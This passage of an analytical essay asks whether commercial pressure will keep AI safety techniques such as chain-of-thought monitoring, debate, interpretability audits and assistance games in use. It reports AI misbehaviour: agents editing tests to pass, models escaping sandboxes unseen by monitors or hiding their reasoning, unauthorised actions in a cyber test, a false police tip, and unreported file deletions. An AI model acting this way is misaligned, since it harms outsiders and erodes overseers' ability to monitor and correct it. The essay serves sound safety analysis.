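Outside enforcement can also expire. Unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules, Meta's obligation to keep the two-hour limit and the overnight block ends by late February 2032, and Meta could then test removing them.

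## Which alignment techniques face the same pressures

Meta already had a working way to hide like counts when the states forced it to hide them from teenagers. Many alignment techniques are much further from a finished product, and companies are mostly free to leave them out. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law.

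The cases so far suggest five questions to ask about any such technique. Does it reduce performance or cost money, as Anthropic's first classifiers did? Does its benefit appear in metrics that companies already track, unlike the benefit of abstention, which most leaderboards don't measure? Does it work without any action by the user? Do rivals have to adopt it too? Who could later remove it?

A company may also use a technique in an audit without building it into a product. Its researchers might spend two weeks examining one model before release and never examine the next, whereas a filter in a product runs on every request. The number of papers on a technique is a poor guide to either kind of use, as with trust labels in the survey of 21 agent products.

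### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read these steps and flag problems. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent edits the test so that the program passes. A monitor can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent thought the test was faulty, but it can if the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the fix is too hard and changing the test would be quicker.

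For monitoring to work, a model's written reasoning has to be readable, so that a person or another model can follow it, and faithful, meaning that the written steps really led to the action. Monitoring works best on hard problems, where a model needs the text as working memory, much as most people need paper for long division.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that companies could lose this advantage. It accepted that monitors miss some misbehaviour, but recommended investing in them alongside other methods and asked developers to consider how design decisions affect monitoring. The warning carried some weight because the paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

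Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can cost money. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors were more effective when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A company could therefore use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, which would match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor but would need more computing. If each answer cost 3 cents instead of 2, a company serving a million answers a day would pay an extra $3.65 million a year. Its customers would wait longer for answers and see no obvious benefit.

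By late 2026, monitoring models' reasoning faced a harder problem than larger computing bills. An earlier OpenAI study had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, which OpenAI called good news for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), however, examined both how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control their written reasoning when told to. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

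If that is right, better pretraining, one of the main ways to improve a model, also makes its written reasoning less useful to a monitor. A company that wanted to preserve monitoring might have to accept a less capable model.

AISI reported a similar trend in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

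AISI also put models in simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) and told them to escape, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Claude refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

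Companies already depend on readable reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one advanced model to review another's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its agents a core pillar of its safety cases. But products don't always use this reasoning; the checker in Claude Code's auto mode is designed to ignore the agent's explanations. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has "no promising backup plan" if written reasoning stops being informative, although the company is investing in other methods.

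A company can lose readable reasoning without deciding to give it up, just as OpenAI lost candour in the GPT-4o update. If training scores a model's reasoning as well as its answer, the model may learn to write whatever scores well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz sums up one disclosure as "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

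### Debate and other help for human judges

A reviewer with ten minutes can't judge a 2,000-line program, which limits what models can learn from RLHF. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, trains two models to argue in front of the reviewer and rewards the winner.

Suppose the first model labels the program safe. The second flags line 412 for sending passwords without encryption. The first responds that the program never reaches that line, and the second cites line 90, which calls it. The reviewer has to read two lines instead of 2,000. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Irving and his co-authors showed that with perfect players, debate would let a judge settle a class of questions that mathematicians believe is far larger than the class a judge could settle by checking a single written proof.

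Real debaters are imperfect, but they can help people find the right answer. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while two models that had read them argued for different answers and quoted passages. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The advantage may be limited to cases where the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Researchers at Google DeepMind found mixed results on questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics problems.

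Simpler forms of help have come closer to everyday use than full debate, which still seems to exist mainly in papers. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Reviewers with its help did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time, and OpenAI said it was beginning to build similar models into its process for rating answers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools, for human raters and for AI models, as an active area of research.

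Commercial pressure affects these methods unevenly. A critic that finds bugs makes a better programming assistant, so a company would want it regardless of safety. The company has less reason to pay for a debate about whether a correct-looking report leaves out something important, because neither the rater nor the customer would have noticed the omission.

Answers that people can check may also be slightly less accurate. In another OpenAI study from 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking its solutions as when checking those of a less heavily trained model. Training for clarity made the solutions easier to check but reduced the gain in accuracy, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

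### Looking inside a model before release

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model produces internally. To look for signs that a model recognises a test, they might record those numbers during obvious tests and ordinary conversations, and find a pattern that separates the two. They then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the pattern probably plays some part in that behaviour.

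Anthropic did something like this while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When it suppressed patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was. Such checks have become more valuable since then. In one AISI test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

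It is less clear that researchers can find a problem nobody has told them about. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams found some of their best evidence in the training data, so the result doesn't show that access to the internals alone would have been enough.

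Products already use probes for the much narrower task of catching misuse. The linear probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers checks Claude's internal activations on every exchange, and Google has put misuse probes into Gemini. Both companies can write thousands of examples of the requests they want to catch, but nobody has a reliable set of examples of a model secretly pursuing the wrong goal. A probe that detects weapons questions using little compute is therefore weak evidence that a probe for hidden goals will be ready soon.

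Using interpretability to audit a model takes researchers' time and may delay the release, but it doesn't make the model's answers slower or more expensive. A company under pressure can drop the audit unusually easily, because the released model would be the same and no customer would notice. There is also no agreed standard for passing, so if an audit finds a suspicious pattern a week before launch, somebody has to decide whether it matters. OpenAI's release reviews could require such an audit, although *Astra is hard to monitor* says the company was not yet using any technique of this kind apart from reading the model's written reasoning.

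### Assistance games

An assistance game is a way of designing an AI system so that it tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, and has to learn it from what the person says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2016 and soon afterwards used it to show why such a system would let people switch it off.

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old customer records. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that deleting a certain folder is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8, because she still needs it. Deleting the folder immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the agent asks first and she answers correctly, it deletes the folder only when that helps her, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action,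 the gain from asking is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over what the agent thinks possible. The gain is never negative, and in this example it is 3.2. It falls to zero when the agent is certain, because the answer could not change what it does.

The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 9.2*e*, which is better than deleting immediately if *e* is below about 35%. An agent that is 98% sure she wants the folder gone would ask only if *e* were below 1.6%. Not asking is dangerous when the agent's confidence is misplaced. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a system with a mistaken model of what people want may stop deferring to them.

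Approval fatigue also makes asking less useful. Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command 86% of the time. If the user approved harmful deletions at that rate and approved all the useful ones, asking would be worth about 3.2, only 0.4 more than deleting immediately. The disruption to her could easily outweigh that gain.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft, where a player could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish their buildings. No leading chat assistant is publicly known to use this kind of training. Chat assistants do ask clarifying questions and request approval, but because of ordinary training or fixed rules.

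A company would probably want only the half of the idea that lets an assistant work out what people want from a few hints. That assistant would sell well, while one that often stops to check with users might lose to a rival that interrupts them less. Companies similarly kept GroupLens's predictions and dropped most of the control it gave users.

### The five questions applied

| | Readable reasoning | Debate and critics | Interpretability checks | Assistance games |
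|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Longer answers, possibly weaker models | More computing in training, sometimes less accuracy | Staff time and delays | Interruptions and a new training method |
| Benefit in numbers companies watch | Little | Yes for bugs, little for subtle deception | Little, except in misuse filters | Yes for learning goals, little for deferring |
| Works without user action | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since someone must answer |
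| Needs rivals to adopt it | Probably, if it limits capability | Mostly no | Only if it delays releases | Perhaps, if users dislike questions |
| Who could remove it | The developer, even by accident | The developer | The developer, by skipping an audit | The developer, or users who switch off questions |
| Use in late 2026 | Routine inside companies, but weakening | Critics in training, debate in research | Some audits, with narrow probes in products | Research |

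If the original developer lets people download the model, later developers could also remove its safety features. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 report notes that researchers have used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse "unlearning", which is meant to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If debate were used only in training, the finished model would have no debate component to switch off, but later training could still undo the effects of debate.

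### Whether the alignment tax is small or negative

Some people doubt that the history of social media is a good guide to these techniques. A feed can earn more by keeping people scrolling against their own wishes, and most of its users pay nothing. But a business that pays for an agent wants the work done, and if the agent fakes its results, the business loses money and may choose another supplier. On this view, the alignment tax is small and may even be negative, as it was for InstructGPT, whose answers people strongly preferred to GPT-3's. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheating makes AI systems less useful and reliable as well as less safe.

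The opposing argument is that customers notice only some harms. Suppose a company sells a million agent tasks a month, and a technique costing $200,000 a month cuts cheating from 4% of tasks to 1%, preventing 30,000 cases. If customers would have noticed half of those cases, and each one noticed costs the company $20 in refunds and lost business, the technique saves $300,000 a month, so the tax is −$100,000.

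Suppose a second technique, at the same price, prevents an agent from causing $50 million of damage to outsiders once in every 100 million tasks. It prevents an average of $500,000 of damage a month, far more than its cost. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the technique saves the company $50,000 a month, which is $150,000 less than it costs. Without the technique, the accident would happen only about once every eight years, so a manager could reject it and never see the consequences.

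AI agents have already harmed people who did not buy them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate does not apply to ordinary products. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other incidents from the same year, including one where Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

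### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that partly support the optimists. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

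| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents to programmers, had the seven lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, though the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Evidently a company can greatly reduce cheating and still sell a leading model.

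The table doesn't show that customers caused the improvement. The companies may have trained against cheating because their own safety staff asked them to, or because incidents that summer had embarrassed them. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs and was still on the market, so commercial pressure doesn't eliminate even fairly visible cheating. The rates may also understate cheating if some models recognised the tests, although Gray Swan keeps the test items private. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

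Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about large ones. This may be true, but a model that rarely cheats on small tasks could still occasionally do something terrible. If a model takes a disastrous action once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it. In a service that runs a million tasks a day, it would happen ten times a day on average.

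### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review deals with those rarer and more serious harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, based its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

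Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably unlikely as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

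METR based this fairly brief review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without deeper access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of the conclusions. The review shows that a company with some of the lowest cheating rates and very strong sales could not convince outside experts that its methods would catch a serious problem, though it doesn't show that Claude is misaligned. METR's main reason for expecting little harm will also weaken as models become more capable.

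In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Sales did not reveal the gap. A missing filter doesn't inconvenience anyone with a legitimate request, so customers had no reason to complain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry if it also has leading models, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed safety measures, including strict biological safeguards, that he said had been "very costly to us commercially". This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it counts against the idea that safety pays for itself. If Amodei is right about the costs, Anthropic adopted those measures for reasons other than sales, and a rival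 with different priorities could leave them out.

The optimists are therefore probably right about the harms customers can see, such as faked results and deleted files. For rare disasters and harm to outsiders, the comparison with social media still seems to hold, because the company pays for the protection and other people get most of the benefit.

### What could reduce the pressure

Cheaper methods help when the obstacle is running costs. Anthropic's probe is the best example, since it made a filter affordable without weakening it. Hu, Ward and colleagues are trying to reduce a drawback of training models not to cheat. If developers penalise every case that a monitor catches, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In experiments the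 model still learned the intended task, but the researchers have tried the method only on small models with simple monitors. A cheaper technique would not help much with readable reasoning if the real obstacle is that keeping reasoning readable makes the model less capable.

Published measurements help when companies and customers don't already track a benefit. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to test whether a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour, along with code for calculating a score. If other developers published the same score, buyers could weigh it alongside price and speed. Companies would then have a reason to improve it, but they might also train models to do well on the public questions. Private tests like Gray Swan's reduce that risk, though outsiders can't inspect the questions.

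Joint commitments address competition. Balesni, a lead author on the 2025 warning, was seeking one on readable reasoning before OpenAI fired him. Companies might, for example, agree to limit how hard a problem a model may solve without writing down its reasoning. Regular tests by a body such as UK AISI could give each company confidence that its rivals were complying. But a promise would not be enough if breaking it gave a company a much more capable model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on shared practices that could later become formal standards, though AISI says it is not trying to make them compulsory.

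A legal duty can change what a company gains or loses by using a technique. In the example of the $50 million accident, a company liable for all the damage would save $500,000 a month by spending $200,000. This works less well for a small company that would go bankrupt before paying, so the law might also have to require insurance. Liability also depends on finding out what an agent did and why. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and warns that incident investigations, audits and monitoring could become harder. O'Keefe and Winter argue that companies should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

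A law that required readable reasoning might lead a company to keep producing tidy text that no longer reflected how the model reached its decisions. A law that required companies to show that monitors can catch misbehaviour would be harder to satisfy with such text. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) suggests a suitable standard when it defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The law would still need an outside tester, because a company that checks its own monitor has the same reasons to accept a weak result as one that reviews its own launch.
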